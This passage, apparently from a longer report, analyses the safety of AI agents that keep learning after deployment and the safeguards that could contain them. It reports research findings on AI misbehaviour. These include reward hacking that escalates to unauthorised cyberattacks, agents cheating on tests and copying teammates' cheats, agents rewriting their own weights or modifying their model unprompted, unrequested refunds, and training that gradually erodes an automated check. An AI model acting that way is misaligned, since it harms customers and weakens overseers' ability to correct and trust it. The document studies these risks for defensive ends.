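In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that training had changed a model's behaviour in some other situations but not all. They trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations where the model could see how its work would be graded, it carried out severe misconduct, including unauthorised cyberattacks, to get a better score. The starting checkpoint never made such attacks. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or nothing to gain.

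In these studies, cheating spreads to similar tasks more reliably than it produces a generally bad character. That is still worrying for an agent that learns from its users. A customer judges its work in almost every session, so a habit of satisfying the grader by any means could matter nearly everywhere it works. Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions were much milder than the cheating in these experiments, and may not have spread to other tasks at all.

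### Forecasts of changing values

The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that developers will lose control over how lessons spread if most training happens after release. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward misconduct and add examples of honesty, but afterwards the agent trains on customers' jobs and learns whatever helps it succeed at them. The essay compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. OpenAI lost some control in a milder case, when user ratings helped make GPT-4o flattering.

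This is a forecast, but experiments on forgetting and emergent misalignment have shown the mechanism. How far an agent would drift is much less certain, and depends partly on whether the developer limits how far all updates combined can move the model from the tested version.

The essay also predicts that agents will change their values by thinking about them. It uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Suppose a customer asks a bookkeeping agent for accounts that make a struggling business look healthy. The agent can't both satisfy the customer and be honest, so it might decide to rank helpfulness first. A model with frozen weights and no memory would lose that conclusion when the session ended, while a learning agent might keep it.

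The essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its view of what would trigger such changes. It relies mainly on philosophical examples, so this forecast deserves less confidence than the first. The type of training matters too. In a loop like Cursor's, a new conclusion would normally become more common only if sessions that contained it earned higher rewards. An agent that chose for itself what to remember could keep a conclusion that had earned no reward.

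The third forecast is that values will spread between instances, the many copies of a model that run at the same time. Today, copies mostly have to influence one another through people. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to share prompts that bring the same persona back in other chats. Copies that share memories or weight updates could influence one another directly. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that some values have an advantage in spreading, because an instance that wants long-term influence has a motive to pass its values on to later versions.

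A habit could spread quickly even if training favoured it only slightly. If a habit appears in 1% of sessions and each update raises its odds by 10%, it will appear in half of all sessions after about 48 updates, or ten days if updates come every five hours. The same arithmetic applies to good habits, and a habit can spread this way without any instance intending it. Developers could watch for habits that grew this quickly without knowing whether a value lay behind them.

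Its authors think companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents whose updates are unlimited and unreadable. They also see a benefit in learning after deployment, because a developer that noticed a new kind of mistake could quickly train the agent to avoid it.

### Training methods that limit the spread

Cursor's need for on-policy data might provide some protection against changes to behaviour in other tasks. A model that learns from its own outputs mostly becomes more or less likely to do things it already does, which should disturb its other behaviour less than copying another model would. This fits the three-subject test on Qwen3-8B, where SDFT did not cause forgetting.

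Dubiński and colleagues tested on-policy data more directly. They trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions while instructing it to get such questions wrong. When they gave it the same instruction and asked about other subjects, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Under either a similar instruction or an opposite one, the version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B, so a developer couldn't rely on it alone.

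Those results also show a weakness of inoculation prompting, because the instruction that made bad behaviour acceptable in training later triggered it. In a live loop, a developer who put the instruction in the prompt while the agent worked would be telling an agent with a real customer that cheating is fine. The developer could instead add the instruction only when training on the session, but the model would then be learning from answers it gave to a different prompt, so the data would no longer be fully on-policy.

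Preventing the cheating avoids this problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties for detected cheating with inoculation prompting in a small model, Qwen3-4B. The best methods performed about as well as training in an environment where cheating was impossible. But penalties work only on cheating that is detected.

Developers could also repeat character training, which teaches a model the personality and values they want it to have. The continual-learning essay suggests doing a little each day before the updated model returns to service. Much like replay, this would rehearse behaviour that the day's sessions had neglected. The essay gives no measurements of how well this works, and Jose and Stastny's documents are a warning that a model can express the right attitude without the training having the intended effect.

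A more ambitious approach is to prove that an update can't do a certain kind of damage. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a safe range for every weight, so that the model still meets a chosen standard on the old task as long as every weight stays within its range. If an update moves a weight out of its range, the program moves it back to the nearest edge.

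Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request when w₁ + 2w₂ is above 1, and both weights are currently 1. If each weight may vary only between 0.5 and 1.5, the lowest possible total is 1.5, so the model will always refuse. An update that changed w₂ to −0.2 would lower the total to 0.6 and make the model comply, but the program stops w₂ at 0.5, so the total falls only to 2. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, even if an attacker supplied the data.

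For a whole category of requests, the developer has to estimate performance from a sample, which calls for a safety margin. With N test examples, one standard margin is

√( ln(1/β) / 2N )

where β is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 examples and a 1% chance of error, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. To certify at least 90% accuracy, the developer would have to show that no weights within the ranges score below 94.8% on the sample.

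Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for small image classifiers. They also certified hate-speech filters in which a frozen language model turned each message into a list of numbers and only the final layer learned from new data. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, and can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. Developers could therefore apply the method to an abuse filter of this type much sooner than to an agent like Composer, which updates all its weights. They also have to express the protected behaviour as a score on test examples, which is straightforward for hate speech but much harder for an agent's honesty about its own work.

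## What changes when the learner can act and its errors cost more?

An abuse filter that learns something wrong gives some messages the wrong score, whereas a bookkeeping agent that does so may pay the wrong supplier. The agent may also start avoiding the kind of invoice that would have exposed the mistake. If it has access to training tools, it could even change its own weights.

### Agents that choose their own lessons

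Recommenders influence the data they learn from, as the theory of performative prediction describes, but engineers decide what kind of choice a recommender makes. An agent's behavior can also determine which tasks enter its log. Suppose the bookkeeping agent can hand an invoice to a human accountant. It handles 95% of domestic invoices correctly but only 50% of foreign ones, which are a fifth of the total, so its success rate is 86%. If training teaches it to hand over every foreign invoice, its success rate on the invoices it still handles is 95%. The customer might be happy with this, but the log would no longer contain foreign invoices, so the agent would never get better at them.

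*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in small web-searching agents that went through repeated rounds of learning. In each round the agent attempted some tasks, a language model summarised the lessons, and training wrote those lessons into the agent's weights. The first round helped, but with some methods later rounds left the agent worse than the original model. After three rounds, one version answered prematurely 63.8% of the time. In some cases it ran no searches at all, and logs of those attempts contain little that could teach the next version to search.

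The agents did better when they learned from complete demonstrations written by a copy of the model that could read the lessons. Training them by correcting their own attempts was less stable. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the teacher making only local repairs to attempts that had already gone wrong. The result counts against on-policy data, even though such data limited the spread of bad behaviour in GPT-4.1. Cursor's loop learns from rewards, not corrections, so it may not fail in the same way.

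Models that set their own exercises can also become less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternately writes coding problems and solves them. All of them became less safe, and checks every ten training steps showed a gradual decline. A computer-using agent that practised on its own recent failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

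Alssum and colleagues found that ordinary school maths, chosen by researchers, also weakened refusals, so the agent choosing its own exercises may not be the main cause. But a developer who picks the exercises knows which behaviour they neglect and can add examples of it. This is harder when the agent picks them.

An agent can also spend its employer's money to get good feedback, which an ad-click model can't do. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose saved memories link refunds with satisfied customers, so it offers refunds that nobody requested. They tested seven leading models on 40 cases with memories of this kind. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the company, in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the memories by hand and did not change any weights in this test. In an update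 loop, though, each unnecessary refund would bring a grateful reply that would train the next version to give more refunds.

### Trying things when some mistakes are permanent

A model explores when it tries an action that it doesn't expect to be best, to learn what happens. Advertising companies can do this cheaply. If one shows a random ad on 500 visits and loses a cent each time, the experiment costs $5. Composer explores too, because each session contains some random variation, and a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. The bookkeeping agent, however, can't recall a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn.

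*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most mathematical guarantees for learning systems assume every mistake is recoverable. The guarantees usually limit regret, which is the learner's total shortfall compared with some good way of behaving. They allow regret to keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the number of tasks. For example, a learner might make 1,000 mistakes in its first million tasks and 10,000 in its first 100 million, so its error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. That would be a very good result for a system that sells ads, but if one mistake can bankrupt a customer, the total number of mistakes matters more than the rate.

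Plaut and colleagues instead let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on task t, so that the chance of avoiding it altogether is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

If an agent is 99.99% safe on each task, it has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a catastrophe.

They propose giving the agent a mentor it can ask what to do. They prove that in general an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods, however, the agent can ask less and less often while its regret, measured against the mentor, approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this result and does not require the mentor to be perfect. But the agent only becomes nearly as safe as its mentor, so a careless mentor gives little protection.

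*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a more pessimistic theorem about agents that are guaranteed to eventually behave as well as possible in any environment they might face. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or left unable to bring about its own destruction, which the paper calls being incapacitated.

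Developers don't hold real agents to that standard. A language model has read about deleted databases, so it doesn't need to delete one to learn that doing so is a bad idea. The theorem is still relevant to dangers that nobody has described, which an agent could discover only by trial. Training can also have real consequences. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on a coding agent called ROME, describes actions during reinforcement learning that had unrequested effects outside the intended sandbox.

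### Models that change their own weights

An ad-click model only outputs a probability, so it can't retrain itself. A coding agent can write and run a training program, and a sufficiently capable model may be able to change its weights without one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter open model its own graded answers to maths problems and let it read, overwrite and test its weights. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out its edits by reasoning. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

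That was the best result from eight sessions. In five of them, the model withdrew its edit after testing it. The original model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The successful edit changed one setting by the same amount in many layers, after which fewer answers reached the limit. The edit therefore seems to have helped the model finish its answers more than it taught the model new maths. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that such gains build on one another.

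The result depended heavily on the model's size. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, while the 9-billion-parameter version submitted one that reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. If the ability to self-edit keeps growing with size, frontier models may be much better at it. Fan and colleagues want developers to test every self-edited model for safety as well as for the task, and a person to confirm it before anyone uses it.

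The researchers had asked that model to improve itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a maintenance agent that, without being told to, changed the model that powered both its application and the agent itself.

An agent in charge of training may also cheat on the test that measures the result. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had ten hours to improve a small model's score on a benchmark. Some trained the model on the test questions, and others downloaded a ready-made checkpoint and submitted it. A judge looked for such cheating and gave offenders the untrained model's score. Without cheating, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for versions trained by the models' developers, though newer agents would probably do better.

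An advertising company's click model has no access to the program that scores it or the tool that releases it. Developers of coding agents would have to create this separation deliberately, since the permissions that let an agent maintain software may also let it change its own tests.

### Cheating that passes between agents

Agents that work together can pick up bad habits from one another even if their weights never change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete properly. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

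Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. The agents could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. Once it had accepted one, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Every agent in these experiments used a released model with fixed weights, so the experiments tested imitation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, without the example itself, the rate fell to 39%. The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted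 cheat.

Learning after deployment could make the habit permanent. Suppose one task in 100 has a faulty test and the update loop trains on all accepted work. At the rates Vaid measured, every 10,000 sessions would add about 7 cheats to the training data if the agents worked alone, and 94 if they had all seen an accepted cheat. Vaid leaves open whether training on such data causes lasting misconduct, but the experiments on reward hacking in training suggest that at least the cheating would persist.

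There is also evidence that cheating can spread in the opposite direction, from a model's weights to the agents it works with. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen cheating in four open models. The cheating then passed to other agents through shared code, memory and plans, and small open models influenced stronger commercial ones. If both routes operate in one product, a cheat could spread among agents during the day and enter all their weights at the next update.

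### What does an error cost before anyone fixes it?

A developer can estimate the damage from a bad update with a simple formula:

loss before repair = errors per hour × cost per error × hours to detection

The table compares two cases with invented numbers. In the first, an ad system overcharges advertisers by a tenth of a cent on each of 250 million impressions. In the second, agents complete 25 million tasks and make one irreversible $10,000 error per 100,000 tasks.

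| | Ad pricing error | Agent error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per hour | 25 million | 25 |
| Cost per error | $0.001 | $10,000 |
| Hours to detection | 10 | 10 |
| Loss before repair | $250,000 | $2.5 million |

The agents lose ten times as much money while doing a tenth as many tasks. The ad company can also refund the advertisers, but the agents' customers won't get their money back unless the developer compensates them.

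The comparison depends heavily on the agents' error rate. At one such error per million tasks, the two losses would be equal, and at a lower rate the agents would do less damage than the pricing error. But the agents' errors would probably take longer to detect. The pricing error affects every impression, so the day's revenue would look wrong. The agents get 99,999 tasks in 100,000 right, and a staged release might easily miss an error that rare. If detection took 30 days instead of ten hours, the agents' loss would reach $180 million.

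### Copies that fail together

The formula gives the expected loss but not its distribution, which depends on whether errors coincide. Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about one company a day has an error, and more than six on the same day is very rare. If they coincide perfectly, no company has an error on most days, but about once every three years all 1,000 have the same one at once. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but when the errors coincide, the companies compete for the same accountants, insurers and support staff.

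Agents with shared weights are closer to the second case, because a habit learned in one update is present in every copy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how similar the errors of such agents are when they answer forecasting questions. The correlation, ρ, averaged 0.68 between agents using the same model. The number of independent forecasters to which N such agents are equivalent is

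N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

so ten agents are worth only about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

This makes it less useful to have one copy check another. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, both will miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but about 7% if their misses have a correlation of 0.68. Reviewing a payment is a different task from forecasting, so the correlation for payments could be higher or lower.

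Using another company's model as the reviewer may help less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with shared components are more likely to give correlated outputs.

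A single fault can already cause problems in many places at once. An error in Google's click model can affect every auction, and one faulty file stopped much of Cloudflare's network. Copies of a model with frozen weights also share flaws, but users have time to find and work around them. An update loop can add a new flaw to every copy within hours, and if those copies are agents, some of the resulting losses would be permanent.

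### Were recommenders' mistakes really so cheap?

Pricing a recommender's mistake at a fraction of a cent leaves out the recommender's effects on society. Facebook's researchers thought that its ranking had made the feed angrier, and the experiment on X found that an algorithm could shift political views. A company can't undo these effects with a refund, and the formula can't capture them because no single recommendation is the error.

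This is a good reason not to treat recommenders as harmless. The evidence that they have done grave damage remains disputed, but if they have, a bad recommender could easily have harmed society more than the agents in the table. A recommender's harm builds up through billions of small nudges, so a company that notices early can prevent most of it, but a single action by an agent can do all its damage before anyone can notice.

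Permissions and human approval might prevent that action. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for which Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents. Of those calls, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Many of the irreversible actions would be minor, such as sending an email to a customer.

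But a long task contains many tool calls, and if irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 200 calls would have an 80% chance of including at least one. Humans were also involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data to check most of Claude's classifications, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo many mistakes.

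People are also poor at approving individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the requests they see. In a controlled study, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell to about 5% when testers had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that uses the automated check, but these factors don't easily explain such a large gap.

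The result also weakens the case for a human mentor. An agent that learned to be nearly as safe as these testers would still run most of the dangerous commands. But people seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. If an agent asked for approval only before irreversible actions, it would make one or two requests in a 200-call task, and people might read them.

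In the illustrative example, reviewers as inattentive as the testers would reduce the agents' loss from $2.5 million to about $2.2 million. The automated check would reduce it to about $275,000, close to the loss from the ad error. That assumes the check detects mistaken payments as reliably as dangerous commands, which is doubtful because a mistaken payment can look normal.

A learning agent could also make the check less effective. Suppose the check blocks 98% of one type of harmful shortcut and 8% of another, and 90% of shortcuts are of the first type. It then blocks 89% of shortcuts overall. Blocked shortcuts don't complete the task, so training would favour the second type. Once the two types were equally common, the check would block only 53%, even though nobody had changed it and no agent had tried to evade it.

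Fixed limits are harder to weaken because the bank or another outside system enforces them, whatever the agent has learned. A $500 limit on each payment would reduce the loss in the example to $125,000, as long as a daily limit also stopped the agent from splitting a large payment into small ones. But a person would have to approve every larger invoice, and a payment limit wouldn't prevent an email that gives a customer the wrong tax advice.

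## Which industrial safeguards would still work, and which need replacing?

Several safeguards that advertising and recommendation companies already use, including checks on incoming data and records of every version, should carry over well because they don't require judging whether an agent's work is good. A bank can likewise enforce a payment limit without judging the work. Staged releases, A/B tests and most other release checks depend on someone noticing that a new version is worse, which is much harder with an agent.

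Frequent updates alone don't rule these safeguards out. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, studied 3,000 pipelines at Google that trained more than 450,000 models over about four months. On average, a pipeline updated its models seven times a day, more often than Composer's five-hour cycle allows, and about 1% of pipelines did so over 100 times a day. Only one retraining in four led to a release. Some of the other models failed a check or were no better than the version in use, but the software also held some back to avoid releasing too often, so we can't tell from this figure how many bad models the checks caught.

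### Checking data before training

A data validation program compares each new batch of data with rules about its form and with earlier batches. If one ad record in 1,000 normally lacks a country and the figure jumps to one in ten, something has probably broken. In some of the pipelines that Xin and colleagues describe, a failed check stops every later step, so the model never trains on the bad batch.

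Most of this would work for an agent. A program can check that a transcript contains every tool result and that each reward belongs to the right session. It can also recalculate the probability of each token in a reply, using the weights that supposedly produced it. If many of those probabilities are close to zero, the serving software has probably replaced the model's choices, as one of Anthropic's bugs did in 2025. None of these checks requires judging whether the agent's bookkeeping was right.

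Validation depends on engineers knowing what correct data look like. Xin and colleagues found that the data for consecutive updates overlapped heavily but still differed significantly in distribution, so the rules have to allow for normal change. An agent's tasks vary more than ad clicks do, so the rules for its data would have to be looser. Misleading feedback in the correct format, such as a thumbs-up on a flattering answer, would also pass validation.

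An agent writes much of the data that its validation program inspects, a problem that ad systems mostly avoid. Cursor's rule of discarding invalid tool calls was ordinary data cleaning, but Composer learned to exploit it. Silently dropping bad examples is safe only when the model can't influence which examples are bad, so a validation program for an agent should stop the whole batch or count a malformed example as a failure.

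### Records, caps and delays

Validation will miss some faults, and engineers then need to know which checkpoints learned from the bad data. Google's pipelines record which data and program runs produced each model. These records can have as many as 6,900 entries for one pipeline, and they work the same way whether the model predicts clicks or edits ledgers.

How engineers can undo bad learning depends on how the model trains. Some pipelines train each new model on a moving window of data, such as the last two days. If each model starts from scratch, bad data from Tuesday stops having an effect once Tuesday leaves the window. Cursor's loop continues from the previous weights, so every later checkpoint inherits whatever the model learned on Tuesday. Engineers can use the record to find the last clean checkpoint, but to keep the useful lessons since then, they have to retrain from that checkpoint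 without the bad sessions. That requires storing the sessions. The bookkeeping agent's sessions are full of customers' invoices, which customers may reasonably want deleted.

Oxford AIGI suggests that regulators should require detailed logs of what a model learned while in use. Developers can already log which sessions went into an update, but working out what the model learned from them is a much harder research problem.

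Capping the data taken from each source limits how much one customer can change the model. It protects against poisoning and accidents, such as a customer's broken script that sends the same complaint 5,000 times. A fixed cap of, say, 20 examples per customer would not weaken as the product grew, whereas a cap set as a share of the data would. With a cap of 0.1%, one customer could supply 100 examples in a batch of 100,000, but 10,000 in a batch of 10 million, and Souly and colleagues found that the success of an attack depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. Both kinds of cap assume that different accounts belong to different people, and both throw away data from the heaviest users, whose work may be the most useful to learn from.

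A delay between collecting data and releasing weights trained on that data gives people time to find faults. Anthropic fixed or reversed three of the six problems in Claude's systems in 2025 and 2026 within nine days of their start. A learning model that waited ten days before training on its sessions could have avoided using any data from those three.

For an ad model, the drawback of this delay is that its weights are ten days older. The drawback is greater for a loop that needs on-policy data. If Cursor kept releasing every five hours but trained on ten-day-old sessions, the data would come from a version 48 updates behind. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on another version's data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The developer could keep the data on-policy by leaving one checkpoint in service throughout the wait, but could then update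 only once every ten days. Delay would therefore still work well as a protection, but with much greater disadvantages than for an ad model.

### Rollback restores the weights and little else

Rollback replaces a bad checkpoint with an earlier one. It works against almost any fault in the weights, whatever caused it, if someone notices the fault and a good earlier version exists and still runs. An old checkpoint may fail, for example, if the developer has since renamed a tool and the checkpoint calls it by its former name. Engineers can find such problems in advance by regularly sending a small share of traffic to an older version. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o, and a learning agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

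When an ad seller restores an old model, the next auction uses the old predictions, and the company can refund the overcharged advertisers. Restoring an old version of an agent leaves more damage to repair. Suppose a bad version of the bookkeeping agent spends a weekend telling suppliers that their invoices are wrong, and the developer restores Friday's checkpoint on Monday. The suppliers still have the emails, and some may have stopped deliveries. Any files the agent deleted are lost unless someone kept a backup. If the agent persuaded the shop's owner that an illegal tax scheme was legal, the owner will still believe it until someone corrects the advice.

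The restored checkpoint can continue the damage. On Monday morning it reads the weekend's correspondence and saved notes, with nothing in particular to mark them as unreliable. The weekend's sessions may also be in the training queue.

A developer of agents therefore needs a way to reverse actions as well as updates. It could log every external action with a way to undo it, such as a backup of a deleted file or the old value of a ledger entry. During a rollback, it would also set aside the notes and sessions that the bad version produced and notify the people that version had contacted. Some actions cannot be undone, and for those the developer can only prevent the mistake or bear the consequences.

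### What can a 1% release miss?

In a staged release, a small share of traffic gets the new checkpoint first, and engineers widen the release if nothing goes wrong. This works very well for common faults. If the new checkpoint fails once in 1,000 interactions and the first stage covers a million interactions a day, engineers will have about 1,000 failures a day to detect.

Rare faults are different. Consider a product with 100 million interactions a day and a fault that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once in n interactions is

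1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)ⁿ

| Share of traffic on the new version | Interactions in a day | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30% | 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 100% | 100 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

A one-day trial on 1% of traffic will probably miss a fault that would occur about ten times a day after full release. That rate would not matter for badly priced ads, but mistaken payments of $10,000 each would cost $100,000 a day.

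The developer could keep the trial at 1% and run it for 30 days for the same 95% chance of seeing the fault, but a five-hour loop would produce 144 newer versions in that time. The calculation also assumes that someone recognises the failure. If people report only one failure in five, the chance of learning about it on the first day falls from 9.5% to about 2%. Some tasks also don't occur during the trial, so repeated trials in June could miss an error in how a version closes a company's annual accounts.

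To cover such tasks, engineers can run the new version in shadow mode, where it works on real requests but the software doesn't carry out its actions. They could give it last December's accounts and compare its choices with what happened. Ad models only have to produce a prediction, but an agent's second action depends on the result of its first. The method therefore transfers well only until the new version departs from the recorded session. After that, the record no longer shows how the supplier or the software would have responded.

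Staged release also conflicts with Cursor's way of training, because a version that serves 1% of users produces only 1% of the on-policy data. If Cursor normally needed two hours to collect enough sessions for an update, it would need 200 hours, or more than eight days, at 1% of traffic. A company that trains an ad model can still learn from the other 99% of users' clicks during a staged release.

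### Comparing groups of users

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the versions. It can detect a small decline in anything the developer measures. Its best-known limitation is that the result depends on what the developer chooses to measure, which is why the flattering GPT-4o update did well in its test.

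The test also assumes that one user's version doesn't affect another user's results, which is a reasonable approximation for many ads. But two programmers on the same team may have different versions of Composer, and each version then edits code that the other wrote. If the new version leaves confusing code behind, both groups get worse results, so the comparison doesn't show the harm.

Assigning whole companies to one version avoids most of this, but it makes the test less precise because people in the same company have similar results. The number of users needed rises by a factor of

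1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of users in each company and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 50 users per company and a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 5.9 times as many users. Large products could afford this, while an agent with a few hundred business customers probably could not.

A holdback keeps some users on an older model for months, which can reveal changes too slow for an ordinary A/B test to detect, as well as small losses that add up over many updates. If the success rate starts near 80%, about 1,000 scored tasks from each group are enough to detect a total loss of five percentage points. Holdbacks may therefore be more valuable for a model that changes every five hours than for one that changes once a year.

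A holdback keeps some customers on an older model for comparison, but that model's results change too. Its knowledge becomes outdated, so the updated model can look better even if it has lost some abilities. The developer may also have to repair a security flaw in the older model, which changes the baseline. Customers in the holdback are paying for a version that the developer believes is worse. Rotating them out every few months would be fairer, but the holdback could then miss effects that take longer to appear.

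### Fixed tests and false alarms

A regression test runs each new checkpoint on a fixed set of cases that earlier versions handled correctly. It is a good way to stop known faults from returning. Cursor runs a set of tests on Composer before each release, and an agent's developer could add a new case after every incident.

A fixed test relies on the next failure resembling an earlier one, which is much more likely for a spam filter than for an agent that takes on unfamiliar work. Frequent releases also produce many false alarms, because an agent's answers vary from run to run. If each of 200 independent tests fails a good checkpoint 1% of the time, 87% of good checkpoints will fail at least one test. Engineers who see several false alarms a day will be tempted to ignore the results.

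Developers could block a release only when a test fails twice in a row, which would reduce false alarms to about 2% of good checkpoints. But a dangerous fault that makes the test fail in 30% of runs would then block a release only 9% of the time. It would be safer to rerun the test only after harmless failures and have a person examine any dangerous one, such as an unauthorised payment. Human review is slower, but such failures should be uncommon.

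### Limits on how far the model can move

If release tests can't keep up, a developer could restrict what an update can change. Oxford AIGI proposes a drift bound, which would require a model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. If it moved too far, the developer would have to evaluate it again.

One possible measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which researchers already use to keep a model close to an earlier version during training. If p(a) is the tested checkpoint's probability of an action a, and q(a) is the current model's, then

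D = Σ q(a) ln [ q(a) / p(a) ]

D is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the change is. If the agent goes from using a friendly greeting in 50% of sessions to 70%, that change alone gives a D of 0.082. If it goes from making an unauthorised payment in one session in 10,000 to one in 100, D is only 0.036. A general limit strict enough to prevent the second change would also prevent the first. The developer could set separate limits for dangerous actions, but would have to know which actions to list.

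Many training methods keep each version of a model close to the one before it, but a long series of small changes can still add up to a large one. Limiting the model's distance from a single tested checkpoint prevents this. But after months of useful learning the model will reach that limit, and the developer will have to test a newer version thoroughly before measuring distance from it instead.

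Researchers have tested parts of this idea. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' weight ranges gave guarantees, but only for small or simple models, and SDFT prevented forgetting in one small test. Neither result shows that a bound can keep a frontier agent safe through hundreds of updates.

### Separate parts, written notes and internal checks

Oxford AIGI also proposes dividing a model into a stable part that holds its safety behaviour and an adaptable part that learns from use. Today's models have no such boundary. A developer can freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, but this doesn't freeze the behaviour. Suppose the original weights give refusal a 2-point lead over compliance, and the extra weights learn to add 3 points to compliance. The model will now comply, even though the original weights haven't changed.

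Separation would help more in limiting how far a mistake spreads. If each company had its own set of extra weights, one customer's supplier discount would not leak to another, and the developer could delete everything the agent had learned from that customer. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, though they don't describe this design or report any results. But each set would have to learn from far less data, and a fault in one would be harder to notice.

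Written notes don't change the weights at all. A person can read, correct or delete a note, and the weights are still the ones tested in the model's last safety evaluation. Notes have also been tested more than the other proposals, with mixed results. A written playbook helped a model with short email tasks, but in *Continual Learning Bench* one note-taking system did worse than simply keeping the interaction history. Notes can also create bad habits, as when stored memories led Shao and colleagues' agents to give unnecessary refunds.

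Those memories would have looked harmless to most reviewers. A million customers with 50 notes each would also have 50 million notes, too many for people to read, so software would have to do most of the checking. The advantage over weights is that once people discover a problem, they can search for the notes responsible. I expect notes to work best for facts about one customer, such as a supplier's discount, and less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

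The fourth proposal, from Oxford AIGI, is to check a model's internal safety features after every update, which would require automated tools that don't exist yet. Li and colleagues' work on predicting misconduct from internal activity comes closest, but they did not track a safety mechanism through a long series of updates. This proposal is the furthest of the four from practical use, so a developer could use it as an additional warning but shouldn't treat a good result as a reason to release a model.

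### Approving changes before they happen

Medical regulators have faced a version of this problem for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, into law. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

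FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the current edition (August 2025) keeps. The description of modifications lists the intended changes. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

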